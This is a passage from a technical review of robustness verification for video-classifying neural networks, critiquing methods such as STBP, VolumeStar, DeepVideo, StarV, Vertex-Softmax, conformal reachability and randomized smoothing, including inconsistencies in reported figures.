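| Large digits | 0.01 | 0% | 15.8% | 83.2% | 89.2% |
| Large digits | 0.001 | 53.2% | 87.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Human actions | 0.0001 | 20.03% | 49.93% | 48.6% | 61.9% |

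The columns do not all cover the same perturbation set. In the patch column, most pixels cannot change, so a higher percentage there does not show that the verifier is better. On human actions, STBP with patches is 12 points ahead of CROWN-IBP, but STBP without patches is slightly behind it. CROWN-IBP could also verify patches, so a fair comparison would test both methods on the same patches.

Even the whole-frame column may not cover the full L-infinity ball. If the noise had to repeat across frames, the set of allowed disturbances was smaller than the ball. If the noise could differ between frames, the first-layer formula gives the same bounds as ordinary intervals, so any improvement must come from the later layers.

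On large digits, most of STBP's advantage over intervals must come from its use of Lipschitz constants rather than from repetition. At ε = 0.001, intervals verify 53.2% of the clips, and only 71.0% when ε is a hundred times smaller. Making the bounds 1.2 times as tight has roughly the effect of reducing ε by the same factor, so it could hardly raise 53.2% to STBP's 90.6%.

The paper's main claim is that its certified accuracy is up to 1.7 times that of intervals. This matches the result for large digits at ε = 0.001 (90.6 against 53.2), but the ratio is higher in other tests. It is 3.1 for patches on human actions, and 52 for small digits at ε = 0.001 even without patches, because intervals prove almost nothing there. Compared with CROWN-IBP, the increase on large digits at ε = 0.001 is only 4%.

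Several figures in the text of Varghese and colleagues' paper do not match its tables. They write that patches raise certified accuracy on digits from 49.32% to 77.05% at ε = 0.0001, but their tables give 53.2% and 92% for the small digits, and 69.1% and 91.2% for the large ones. They also report certified accuracy above 85% for driving and medical images, but certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which is below 85% on these tasks. The human-action results use 500 clips, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but most are not.

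These errors are a reason to treat small differences between the percentages with caution. They do not affect the first-layer formula, which readers can check by hand.

The values of ε are also very small. Ordinary video stores brightness in whole levels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0001 is about one fortieth of a level, so no single stored pixel can change by so little. Shrinking a frame averages many pixels, so the network's input can vary in finer steps, but a disturbance of this size would still be far too faint to see.

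### The driving network

On the Udacity videos, the network assigns each clip to one of three classes of steering angle. With patches, STBP's certified accuracy is 84.24% at every ε from 0.00001 to 0.01. This equals the network's ordinary accuracy, so STBP proved robustness for all 946 clips (out of 1,123) that the network classified correctly.

A network that nearly always gives the same answer could also produce a result this good. Most driving is more or less straight ahead. If 84.24% of the clips belong to the "straight" class, a network that always answers "straight" is 84.24% accurate, and it is easy to prove that its answer does not change.

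The way certified accuracy falls as ε grows fits this explanation. STBP's drops from 84.24% to 7.24% at ε = 0.1. CROWN-IBP's also falls suddenly, from 84.24% at ε = 0.0001 to 5.61% at 0.001. This would happen if the correct class outscored the others by nearly the same amount in every clip, as it would for a network that hardly responds to its input. On human actions, where the clips presumably differ more, STBP's certified accuracy falls more gradually, from 71.81% to 61.9%, 19.36%, 12.3% and 2.6%.

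The pattern is not proof, because the network might have learned to steer and happen to have similar leads for all the clips. The share of clips in each class and the network's accuracy on each class would settle the question. If the network recognises few of the left and right turns, the 84.24% is almost no evidence about the safety of a steering system.

### Sampling points on an ellipsoid

The third version of STBP estimates the network's output limits by sampling instead of calculating bounds for the later layers. It computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the first-layer ranges, picks random points on its surface, and runs the rest of the network on each point. The highest and lowest scores become the estimated limits. It used 75 points for each digit clip.

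Varghese and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound if the sampled outputs enclose every output from the surface. The proof assumes that the highest and lowest scores over the whole ellipsoid occur on its surface, which is false for ReLU networks. For example, a network can compute ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z|, for z between −1 and 1. In one dimension, the ellipsoid is the interval and its surface is the two endpoints. The output is 1 at both, so the procedure gives 1 as both the minimum and the maximum, but the true minimum is 0, at z = 0. If a classifier's lead were |z| − 0.5, the procedure would certify it as robust even though its answer changes when z is between −0.5 and 0.5.

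More samples cannot solve this problem, because the missing point is not on the surface. Checking only the surface is valid for some networks. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) does this for homeomorphisms, which are continuous functions with a continuous inverse. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023) extends the idea to open maps, a wider class of functions that send every open set to an open set. The function |z| is not an open map, because it sends the open interval from −1 to 1 to a set that includes its lower end, 0. The ellipsoid theorem does not require the function to be an open map. The method for open maps also computes a sound reachable set from the surface instead of sampling points on it. In one example with two outputs, this made the computed set 10.11% smaller in one dimension and 5.29% smaller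 in the other.

Random sampling also misses extremes that do lie on the ellipsoid's surface. Suppose 10,000 first-layer values can each move by r, and the output is their sum. If all the values rise together, the output can rise by 10,000r. At a random point on the ellipsoid, most of the increases and decreases cancel, so the sum typically moves by about 100r. The largest of 75 samples would be around 240r, or 2.4% of the true limit. The sampled ranges look much tighter than proved bounds partly because the samples miss almost all of the range.

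The researchers acknowledge that the sampled result is "a statistical estimate" and not a certificate, but they contradict this in their appendix by calling the range from a finite sample a conservative over-approximation. They suggest several ways to make the method sound, including spreading the points evenly over the surface and testing every corner of the first-layer set. Neither is enough for |z|, because its minimum lies in the interior. They also suggest widening the sampled range with a Lipschitz constant. That would work if the samples also covered the interior, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

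### The speed comparison with VolumeStar

Varghese and colleagues use the ellipsoid version to compare STBP with VolumeStar on traffic signs. At ε = 1/255, they report that STBP verified 99.98% of the clips in 0.10 seconds each, compared with 91.16% in 222 seconds for VolumeStar. At 3/255, they report that STBP verified 91.2% in 0.17 seconds each.

The VolumeStar percentages count proofs, while the STBP percentages count estimates, so the comparison does not show that STBP can prove more. A clip counts as a success for STBP if the network's answer does not change at any sampled point, even if a counterexample exists elsewhere.

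A result of 99.98% is also impossible for a single run on 215 clips. If STBP failed on one clip, the result would be 99.53%, and the next possible value is 100%. An average over about twenty or more runs could give 99.98%, but the description of the test mentions only 215 samples. The 93.1% reported for ε = 2/255 does not fit either, because 200 clips out of 215 is 93.0%.

The networks differed too. The researchers trained their own, with an accuracy of 71.23%, and quoted VolumeStar's results for a network with a reported accuracy of 87.5%. The running times they quoted for VolumeStar also came from a different computer. They reasonably argue that hardware alone cannot explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. They attribute the gap mainly to VolumeStar solving two linear programs per neuron in every layer, whereas STBP calculates its first-layer bounds directly.

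However, the first-layer formula cannot explain most of the saving, because NNV also needs no linear programs in the first layer for a ball. The extra time is spent in later layers, where VolumeStar, unlike STBP, tracks how neurons depend on one another.

The sound versions of STBP are probably much faster than NNV as well. The Lipschitz version took 0.023 seconds on a ten-frame digit clip, while NNV took about 36 seconds on a four-frame one, though again with different networks and hardware. But the traffic-sign comparison gives no percentages for the sound versions, so it doesn't show how many of the 215 clips they can prove robust.

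### Training a network for tight bounds

The bounds also depend on how the network was trained. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the original clips. Adversarial training, which Varghese and colleagues describe in their appendix, also alters each clip with an attack and rewards correct answers on the altered version. The altered clips have little or no influence on training at first, and their influence gradually increases.

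Certified training uses a verifier instead of an attack. Suppose the correct class has a score of 4 and its rival a score of 2, but the verifier can only show that the correct class's score lies between 2 and 6 and the rival's between 1 and 3. In the worst case, the correct class trails by 1. Certified training treats the clip as an error and adjusts the weights until the correct class wins even in the worst case. This produces small weights and few unstable neurons where they affect the bounds, but it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered clips somewhat.

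Such training can let a verifier handle much larger disturbances. For the specially trained image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, the verifier settled most images at ε = 2/255, almost 80 times the 0.0001 in the human-action results above. Varghese and colleagues list combining STBP with certified training as future work.

CROWN-IBP was originally a method for certified training. On the large digits at ε = 0.001, it closes most of the gap between intervals and STBP without assuming any repetition. On the small digits at ε = 0.00001, however, it proves 82.25% of the clips, while plain intervals prove 89.1%. This is odd because with so small an ε, nearly every neuron should be stable, and working backwards through the network should give almost exact bounds. It may be because the CROWN-IBP figures come from separately trained networks with lower accuracy, in which case the columns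 compare training methods as well as verifiers.

Certified training against noise that repeats across frames could favor filters whose weights cancel over time, because these have the tightest bounds. Such filters remain sensitive to flicker, and if their weights cancel completely, they also ignore anything in the scene that stays still. A network trained this way would need a separate test against noise that changes from frame to frame.

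## What can be proved about recurrent networks and video transformers?

Researchers have proved much less about recurrent networks and transformers than about 3D convolutions. For recurrent networks, they have proved guarantees for a video classifier under changes to the video's optical flow and for small networks that process digits or sound. Work on transformers has concentrated on text and small still images. Both designs multiply uncertain values together, whereas a 3D convolution multiplies them only by fixed weights.

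### A memory updated at every frame

A recurrent network processes a clip one frame at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. In a simple version, the memory after frame t is

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the frame at step t, and W, U and b are the same at every step. To verify the network on a 30-frame clip, a verifier unrolls it into a sequence of 30 copies of this layer, each with its own frame as an extra input. The unrolled network has no loops, so methods for still images apply to it.

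The unrolled recurrent network is hard to verify because it is deep. A change in frame 1 passes through 30 ReLUs before it reaches the class scores. A 3D filter also uses the same weights all along the clip, but it is applied at each position in parallel, so a longer clip adds no layers.

Some of the resulting growth comes from the network itself. For example, a network might keep a single number in memory, multiplying it by 0.9 at each frame and then adding a pixel value. If every pixel value can change by up to ε, the number in memory can change by at most 10ε, however many frames the video has. With a factor of 1.1, it can change by about 164ε after 30 frames, so no sound verifier can prove a smaller limit.

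The rest is over-approximation, which builds up across frames as it does across layers. If each step only rotated and reflected the memory, like the layers in the earlier Lipschitz example, intervals would be 32,768 times too wide after 30 frames. Star sets would handle this case exactly because it is linear. But in a real network, they over-approximate each unstable ReLU with a triangle, and the next frame starts from the enlarged set.

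Practical recurrent networks are usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) or GRUs (gated recurrent units). Both control their memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current frame and the previous memory. An LSTM updates each memory value c as follows:

c_t = f × c_{t−1} + i × g

The gate f sets how much of the old value stays, and the gate i sets how much of the new value g enters. Each gate is multiplied by its value, and both factors depend on the altered clip. Their product is therefore not linear in the coefficients of a star set, so the verifier has to over-approximate it.

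A GRU uses a single gate z to control both how much of the old value it keeps and how much of a candidate value it adds. Its new memory is (1 − z) times the old value plus z times the candidate. If the old value and the candidate are both 1, the result is 1 whatever z is. But if z lies between 0.2 and 0.8, interval arithmetic bounds each term by [0.2, 0.8] and gives [0.4, 1.6] for the sum. The analysis then uses this range to bound the gates for the next frame.

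### The maximum safe radius

At CVPR 2020, Wu and Kwiatkowska presented the first guarantee for a video classifier, with a tool called DeepVideo. Their classifier takes one frame per second from a UCF-101 clip, passes each frame through the image network VGG16, and feeds the features to an LSTM. Their method alters the optical flow between neighbouring frames and applies the altered flow to the original frames to produce a new clip.

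The maximum safe radius is the distance from the original flows to the nearest altered flows that change the network's answer, so every smaller change is safe. Local robustness either holds or fails for one chosen ε, whereas this radius shows how far the guarantee could extend.

There are infinitely many possible flows, so the program tests only grid points and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps, as the searches for the worst transformation described earlier do. For example, suppose each correct answer rules out errors within 0.2 of the tested point, and every possible flow is within 0.2 of a grid point. If the nearest grid point with a wrong answer is at a distance of 5, the true radius is between 4.8 and 5.

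Such a grid has to be very fine. With D values and grid spacing τ, the straight-line distance from the centre of a grid cell to the nearest grid point is ½√D × τ. A flow with one value per pixel has 50,176 values for a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, so this distance is 112τ. It is below 0.2 only if τ is below 0.0018.

The argument is also missing a step. The Lipschitz constant describes how the scores respond to pixel values, but the grid measures distances between flows. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by a tenth of a pixel changes each pixel along it by a tenth of the full brightness range, while the same movement on a plain wall changes nothing. A proof needs a limit on how much a change in flow can change the pixels. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that this relation depends on how the program extracts the flow, but do not derive it.

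### A game with two players

Wu and Kwiatkowska describe the search as a turn-based game between two players. Player I picks a flow in the clip, and Player II picks which of its values to change, each by one grid step up or down. The game ends when the network's answer changes or the flows leave the permitted region. If the answer has changed, the reward is the distance from the original flows.

The two players cooperate to find an error, so the game simply splits an optimisation problem into two alternating choices. The lowest reward they can achieve equals the distance to the nearest grid point that the network gets wrong. Calculating this distance directly would take too long, so the program computes upper and lower bounds on it and tightens both as it runs.

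The program finds the upper limit by attacking the network. It estimates how each flow value affects the network's error, then changes the values in the direction that increases the error most. To get these estimates, it alters each pixel of a frame in turn and recalculates the flow, which takes about 30 minutes per frame. Any clip that changes the network's answer gives a valid upper limit, so rough estimates can make the limit higher than necessary but can't make it invalid.

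The lower limit comes from A*, a standard search algorithm. The program keeps a list of grid points it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the point with the lowest estimate and tests its neighbours. The estimate is the point's distance from the original plus a guess at the remaining distance to an error, which must never be too high. Wu and Kwiatkowska base their guess on the size of a grid cell, which is the same everywhere, so the program in effect explores points in order of distance from the original. Once the nearest unexplored point is at a distance of 5, no grid point closer than 5 can change the answer.

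### Results on UCF-101

| Clip | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 after 1,000 iterations | 5,670.31 after 20 iterations |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 after 1,500 iterations | 2,100.45 after 20 iterations |

The upper limit is 107 times the lower one for the hammer throw and 14 times for the gymnastics. Each iteration took minutes, and once the search tree had grown, improving the lower limit could take hours.

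The upper limits are probably much too high. Two classes have equal scores at the edge of the safe region, but the network labelled the altered hammer throw "front crawl" with 99.86% confidence, so the altered clip is likely to be well beyond the edge. Testing clips between the original and the altered one would probably have lowered the limit with little extra computation.

The lower limits are hard to reconcile with a search over every flow value. Each of the 50,176 values in a flow can go up or down, so at least 100,352 grid points lie one step from the original. The search must explore all of these before moving further out, and 1,000 iterations cover only 1% of them. The lower limit would then still be one grid step, so the step would have to be 52.95. With that step, some flows would be more than 5,900 away from the nearest tested point, and the tests could not cover them.

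Presumably the program varied only part of each flow or changed many values together. If so, the guarantee covers only those changes. In a separate test, the limit rose faster when the program could alter fewer flows. The paper gives neither the grid spacing nor the Lipschitz constant, so readers cannot check the guarantee.

A test with brightness is easier to interpret, because all pixels in a frame change together. After ten iterations, the lower limit was 548.68, this time measured between pixel values. A colour frame of this size has 150,528 values, so making two whole frames one level brighter gives a distance of √(2 × 150,528), or almost exactly 548.68. This guarantee is small, covering an increase of only 0.7 of a level if all frames in a four-frame clip become brighter together.

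### Flow or pixels

A guarantee over flow can cover movements that fall outside any L-infinity ball of useful size. If an object moves one pixel further between two frames, pixels at its edge can change from black to white, as they can when the camera moves. The flow changes only slightly, and only in the region around the object.

Pixels can also change without any movement, through noise, a stain or a change of colour. Wu and Kwiatkowska found that brightening a frame hardly affected its flow, and they see it as an advantage that flow is insensitive to such changes. For their network it is a limitation, because the network takes the frames themselves as input and could give a brighter clip a different label even though its flow is almost the same.

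The guarantee applies only to clips made by altering the optical flow of the original frames. Two clips in which nothing moves both have zero flow, even if they show different scenes. If the guarantee covered every clip with similar flow, the safe radius of a still clip would be zero whenever the network classified the two scenes differently.

Tumlin and colleagues call this the only earlier formal verification of video classifiers, and note that it changes the flow, whereas they change the pixels. They overlook the 2025 work on rotation and scaling with H²V, although that method is not sound under all conditions.

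### Reachable sets for LSTMs and GRUs

Reachability analysis can cover noise on a recurrent network's input, but the published tests are small. StarV is a Python tool from the University of Florida and Toyota that computes star sets for LSTMs and GRUs. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues use three-dimensional shapes to over-approximate combined operations, such as a sigmoid (the function that calculates a gate) multiplied by another activation. Each time step in a recurrent network adds new coefficients to the star set. The tool can remove older ones, but this loosens the bounds.

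The tests covered one LSTM and one GRU that classify handwritten digits, with noise on two time steps. StarV proved the most cases on both networks when it solved linear programs. auto_LiRPA, a general implementation of the CROWN approach, proved as many at small ε but fewer than StarV as ε grew. POPQORN, an earlier tool for recurrent networks, gave the loosest bounds. StarV proved its fewest cases when it removed coefficients and used quick estimates instead of linear programs. Two time steps are too few to show how the excess builds up over a clip.

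A video classifier like the one with VGG16 and an LSTM would also need a reachable set for the image network. Tran and colleagues report times for VGG16 alone, on one image with ε at a thousandth of a brightness level. The proof took 642.5 seconds with 200 pixels free to change and 7,708.7 seconds, or over two hours, with 3,000. StarV needed sparse storage for these proofs, and the other tools in the comparison all ran out of memory or reached the 12-hour limit on the largest case. A verifier would have to repeat this work for every frame before starting on the LSTM, even if only 6% of the pixels in each frame could change.

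### Clips of different lengths

Recurrent networks accept clips of any length, but unrolling fixes the number of frames. If a clip can have anywhere from 20 to 30 frames, the reachable set is the union of eleven sets, one for each length, and the network is robust only if all eleven are safe. Checking them all takes modest extra computation when the shorter clips are the beginnings of the longest one, because the set of possible memories after frame 20 is also the starting point for frame 21. A single pass through 30 frames therefore produces all eleven sets of memories, but the verifier still has to pass each one through the final layers and compare the classes.

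Tumlin and colleagues list support for a variable number of time steps, within a fixed range, among the new features of NNV3, but their experiments do not test it. Some of the groundwork comes from Pal's 2024 dissertation, *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which adds variable-length input to NNV for fully connected and one-dimensional convolutional layers, and an over-approximate method for LSTMs. The networks in the LSTM experiments classify sounds, including spoken Japanese vowels. One of them combines convolutions with an LSTM, as the UCF-101 classifier does, but its input is far smaller than video.

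Unrolling cannot give a guarantee that holds for videos of any length, which a camera that runs all day requires. A verifier can instead look for a set of values that the network's memory never leaves once it is inside. For example, suppose each step halves the memory and adds an input between 0 and 1. If the memory is between 0 and 2 before a step, it is also between 0 and 2 afterwards, so a memory that starts in that range stays there.

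Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, were the first to verify properties with no time limit for some recurrent networks that choose actions. They did so in simulated environments from the software libraries Gymnasium and PettingZoo. For properties with a time limit, their method was about ten times as fast as earlier methods.

### Attention across frames

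A video transformer cuts each frame into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. From every token, it calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is also a list of numbers. To update one token, it compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens and gets a score for each:

s_j = (q₁k₁ + … + q_d k_d) / √d

Here q is the token's query, k is the key of token j, and d is the length of both. Softmax divides each e^(s_j) by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The update is the weighted average of the tokens' values.

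Unlike the weights of a 3D filter, which are fixed after training, attention weights depend on the clip, so changing a pixel can alter both the values and how much each one counts. Each patch also interacts with every other patch in the clip. Sixteen frames of 112 by 112 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, give 784 tokens and 614,656 scores in each attention calculation, compared with 2,401 for a single frame. Some video transformers first compare patches within a frame and then patches at the same position in different frames, which reduces the number of scores to about 51,000, but the verifier then has to bound two softmax steps in a row.

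### Products of uncertain numbers

To keep its bounds linear, a verifier encloses each product qk between planes. If q lies between 0 and 2 and k between 1 and 3, then 3q and q + 2k − 2 are both valid upper planes. At q = 0 and k = 3, the product is 0, and the first plane is exact while the second gives 4. At q = 2 and k = 1, the product is 2, and the second plane is exact while the first gives 6. At the midpoint, q = 1 and k = 2, both planes give 3 although the product is 2.

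These errors add up. If the bounds on 64 products are each too high by 1, the bound on the score is too high by 64/√64 = 8. Softmax then raises e to the power of the score, which turns the error into a factor of almost 3,000.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reduces the error by combining the two planes. Taking the lower plane at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound has a fold and is no longer linear. The method expresses the fold with a ReLU, using the fact that the smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), because verifiers already have good linear bounds for ReLUs. A fast version of the method chooses between the planes by a rule, and a slower one searches for the best combination.

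They compared both versions with the standard method on ten transformers that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, with 140 tasks for each. The new bounds were tighter on most tasks, and the slower version gave the clearer improvement. The noise affected the numbers that represent selected words, so these results provide little evidence about networks in which every patch of every frame can change.

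### Bounding softmax

The weights must add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds each one separately ignores this constraint. For example, if three tokens have values 0, 1 and 5, and each e^(s_j) can lie anywhere from 1 to 2, then each weight can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. Separate bounds give a lowest average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.2, but these weights add up to only 0.9.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to calculate the true minimum of the average when each score has its own interval. It proves that if the tokens are sorted from lowest value to highest, the minimum occurs when those up to some point have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. With three tokens, there are four possible dividing points. In the example, these give averages of 2, 1.5, 1.4 and 2, so the minimum is 1.4. For 784 tokens, the program checks 785 candidates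 instead of all 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

No sound method can get a tighter bound from separate score intervals. But the scores are linked because they all depend on the same query, and separate intervals discard that link. In larger networks, the researchers therefore also calculate the ordinary CROWN bound and use the tighter of the two.

They tested the method on small transformers for handwritten digits. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method proved robust.

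| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.03 is almost eight brightness levels, far more than in most of the video tests, and the improvement over CROWN is large. But telling 0 from 1 is easy, and with all ten digits most images remain unproved. Adding the layers that normally follow attention also makes proofs harder. On small pictures of clothing at ε = 0.02, the combined method proved 14.0% of images, compared with 5.6% for CROWN alone.

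More tokens can make proofs harder too. On artificial attention problems at ε = 0.02, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. The digit networks show the opposite trend, perhaps because the 49 tokens come from smaller patches, so fewer pixels affect each one. It is therefore hard to predict how the 784 tokens of a short clip would affect proofs.

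A Lipschitz constant can also bound softmax, because the attention weights, taken together, change at most half as much as the scores. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this fact to build attention modules whose robustness is known in advance, so that researchers can see which verifiers fail to prove it. The scores contain products qk, which change faster when q and k are large, so a Lipschitz constant for attention is valid only over a limited range of inputs.

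### Large transformers

Neither of the two main tools for video handles attention. Tumlin and colleagues state this limitation for NNV3 and report that they have started to extend star sets to transformers. Varghese and colleagues write that sound relaxations for softmax and layer normalisation "are still missing". This is incorrect for softmax. The Vertex-Softmax paper appeared a month before theirs and cites transformer verifiers from 2020 and 2021. However, nobody has shown that the existing sound bounds are tight enough for a video transformer.

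Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each token, is also difficult because it divides by the spread of those numbers, which is itself uncertain. If a number lies between 1 and 2 and the spread lies between 0.1 and 1, interval bounds guarantee only that the result lies between 1 and 20.

Size is also a problem. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters, while ViT-Base, a standard image transformer, has about 86 million. Searches for the worst transformation can handle much larger transformers, because they only run the network and don't need to compute bounds for attention. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), the paper that introduced GeoRobust, analysed vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

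H²V works in a similar way. Varghese and colleagues report testing it on vision transformers and on 3D convolutional networks for video. Researchers could in principle apply it to a video transformer without new bounds for softmax, but the result would be a proof only under the conditions that make H²V sound.

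## What do guarantees based on sampling add?

Guarantees based on sampling can cover networks that are too large for a sound verifier or contain layers it cannot process. These methods only need to run the network many times and examine the outputs, so they work with attention and 3D max pooling. Computing time depends mainly on how long each run takes, not on the number of unstable neurons. The guarantees are weaker, however. Conformal reachability can miss a small share of altered clips. Randomized smoothing covers every clip within a certain distance, but only for a modified classifier.

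### Conformal reachability

For conformal reachability, the user chooses a perturbation set and a probability distribution over it, such as the uniform distribution, which makes every altered clip equally likely. NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes the steps that follow:

1. Run the network on random clips from the set, and use the outputs to train a surrogate, a much simpler network that approximates the original one.
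2. Compute the surrogate's reachable set with star sets.
3. Draw new random clips, the calibration set, and measure the surrogate's error on each.
4. Sort the errors and enlarge the reachable set by one of the largest.

Suppose the surrogate's reachable set puts the correct class's lead between 0.3 and 0.9, and the chosen error is 0.1. The enlarged range is 0.2 to 1.0, so the verdict is "robust". If the chosen error were 0.35, the range would start at −0.05 and the verdict would be "unknown".

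The calibration clips have to be new because the surrogate was fitted to the training clips. A surrogate that had memorised the training clips would have no error on them but might be badly wrong on other clips.

Most networks have several outputs, so the program reduces the errors on each clip to a single number. It divides the error in each output by a scale for that output, taken from the training clips, and keeps the largest ratio. If the ratio it finally chooses is 1.2, the range of every output grows by 1.2 times that output's scale on each side. One guarantee then covers all the outputs together. With separate guarantees for 8 million outputs, each could fail on only about one clip in 8 billion to keep the total failure rate below 0.1%.

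### How many samples it takes

The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the probability that the output for a new random clip falls inside the enlarged set, and it depends on which calibration clips the program draws. Confidence is the probability that those clips give at least the stated coverage. Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 calibration samples for 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence.

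A short calculation explains this number. Let t be the error that exactly 0.1% of random clips exceed. Coverage can fall below 99.9% only if the chosen error is smaller than t. If the program chooses the largest of m calibration errors, this happens only when all m are below t. Each error has a probability of 0.999 of being below t, so the probability that all m are is 0.999ᵐ, which first drops below 0.001 at m = 6,905.

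If the program chooses the second-largest error, the guarantee fails when at most one of the m errors exceeds t. The probability of this is

0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹

It is 0.0010003 for m = 9,229 and 0.0009994 for m = 9,230. The 9,230 samples in NNV3 are therefore the fewest that work with the second-largest error. Using the second-largest error takes a third more samples than using the largest, but it prevents one unusually large error from inflating the whole set.

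The calculation does not use the number of pixels, so 9,230 samples are enough whether one pixel or all 602,112 values in a 16-frame clip can change. A network that processes 100 clips per second would take about a minute and a half to run them. However, the program has to repeat the calibration for every clip it verifies, which would mean almost 2 million runs for the 215 traffic-sign clips from the VolumeStar tests.

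Raising the coverage takes many more samples than raising the confidence. A confidence of 99.9999% takes about 16,700 samples, whereas a coverage of 99.99% takes about 92,300. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used 8,464,287 samples for a coverage of 99.9998% on a network with 60 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The NNV user guide gives example settings of 99% coverage and 99% confidence, for which 662 samples would be enough.

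### An object detector

Tumlin and colleagues tried the method on TinyYOLO, an object detector from the 2023 verification competition. They picked three of the benchmark's 72 problems at random, all with ε = 1/255, and NNV3 verified each in 111 to 132 seconds on a GPU. This shows that the method runs on a network of practical size, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and the inputs were still images.

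A simpler test would give the same assurance about a single property. If the network satisfies the property on all of 6,905 random inputs, the user can be 99.9% confident that it does so on at least 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way. This guarantee follows from the calculation for the largest error, and the test needs no surrogate.

The user can check several properties against the enlarged set, including ones they think of later. The set is an ordinary star set, so NNV can check it with the same routine it uses for sound results. Any conclusion from it still has only the stated coverage and confidence. The method is not sound, because it can return "robust" when a counterexample exists.

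### Segmentation networks

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, sky or pedestrian, so it has far more outputs than a classifier. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues extended conformal reachability to such networks in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, by the same group, gives these figures:

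| Images | Parameters | Output values | Calibration samples | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |
| Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |

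The paper reports 99.7% confidence in every row, although the formula gives 99.9% for Cityscapes. On the other three networks, α,β-CROWN and NNV's sound method ran out of memory on the same machine, which had 48 GB of GPU memory and 512 GB of RAM.

With so many outputs, the set can become too wide to be useful, because the output with the worst relative error determines how far the program widens all the others. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a surrogate that stays very close to the original network. They run the network on about 4,000 training samples and form the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest set without dents that contains them all. The surrogate is the original network with one extra step, which moves any output outside the hull to the nearest point inside it. Its reachable set is then the hull, and its error is zero for outputs that were already inside. To reduce the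 computation this step needs, the program first compresses the outputs to the few directions in which they vary most. For Cityscapes, the researchers used a simpler version that has no surrogate and puts a box around the average output.

The program then checks the range of scores for each pixel. A pixel is robust if the lowest possible score of its original class is above the highest possible score of every other class. It is non-robust if another class always scores higher than the original, and unknown if the ranges overlap. Because one guarantee covers all the scores, all the robust pixels keep their labels simultaneously in at least 99.9% of randomly altered images.

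Hashemi and colleagues tested how loose the set was by running the CamVid network on a million random versions of one image, in which 41,471 bright pixels could become darker. About three outputs in a million fell outside the set, although the guarantee allows a thousand. The set was almost twice as wide as the range of the sampled outputs. Some of this extra width may be necessary, since even a million random images are unlikely to include the extremes.

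### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's answer with a vote. The program makes many copies of a clip, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every clip closer than

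R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower limit on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B is an upper limit for any other class. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. R is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

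With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. Within this radius, an attacker could change a single pixel by up to 81 brightness levels. An attacker who spread the change evenly over the 4,096 values of four small grey frames could change each value by 1.3 levels, so the guarantee covers the whole L-infinity ball with ε = 1/255. In a 16-frame colour clip with 602,112 values, the same attacker could change each value by only a tenth of a level.

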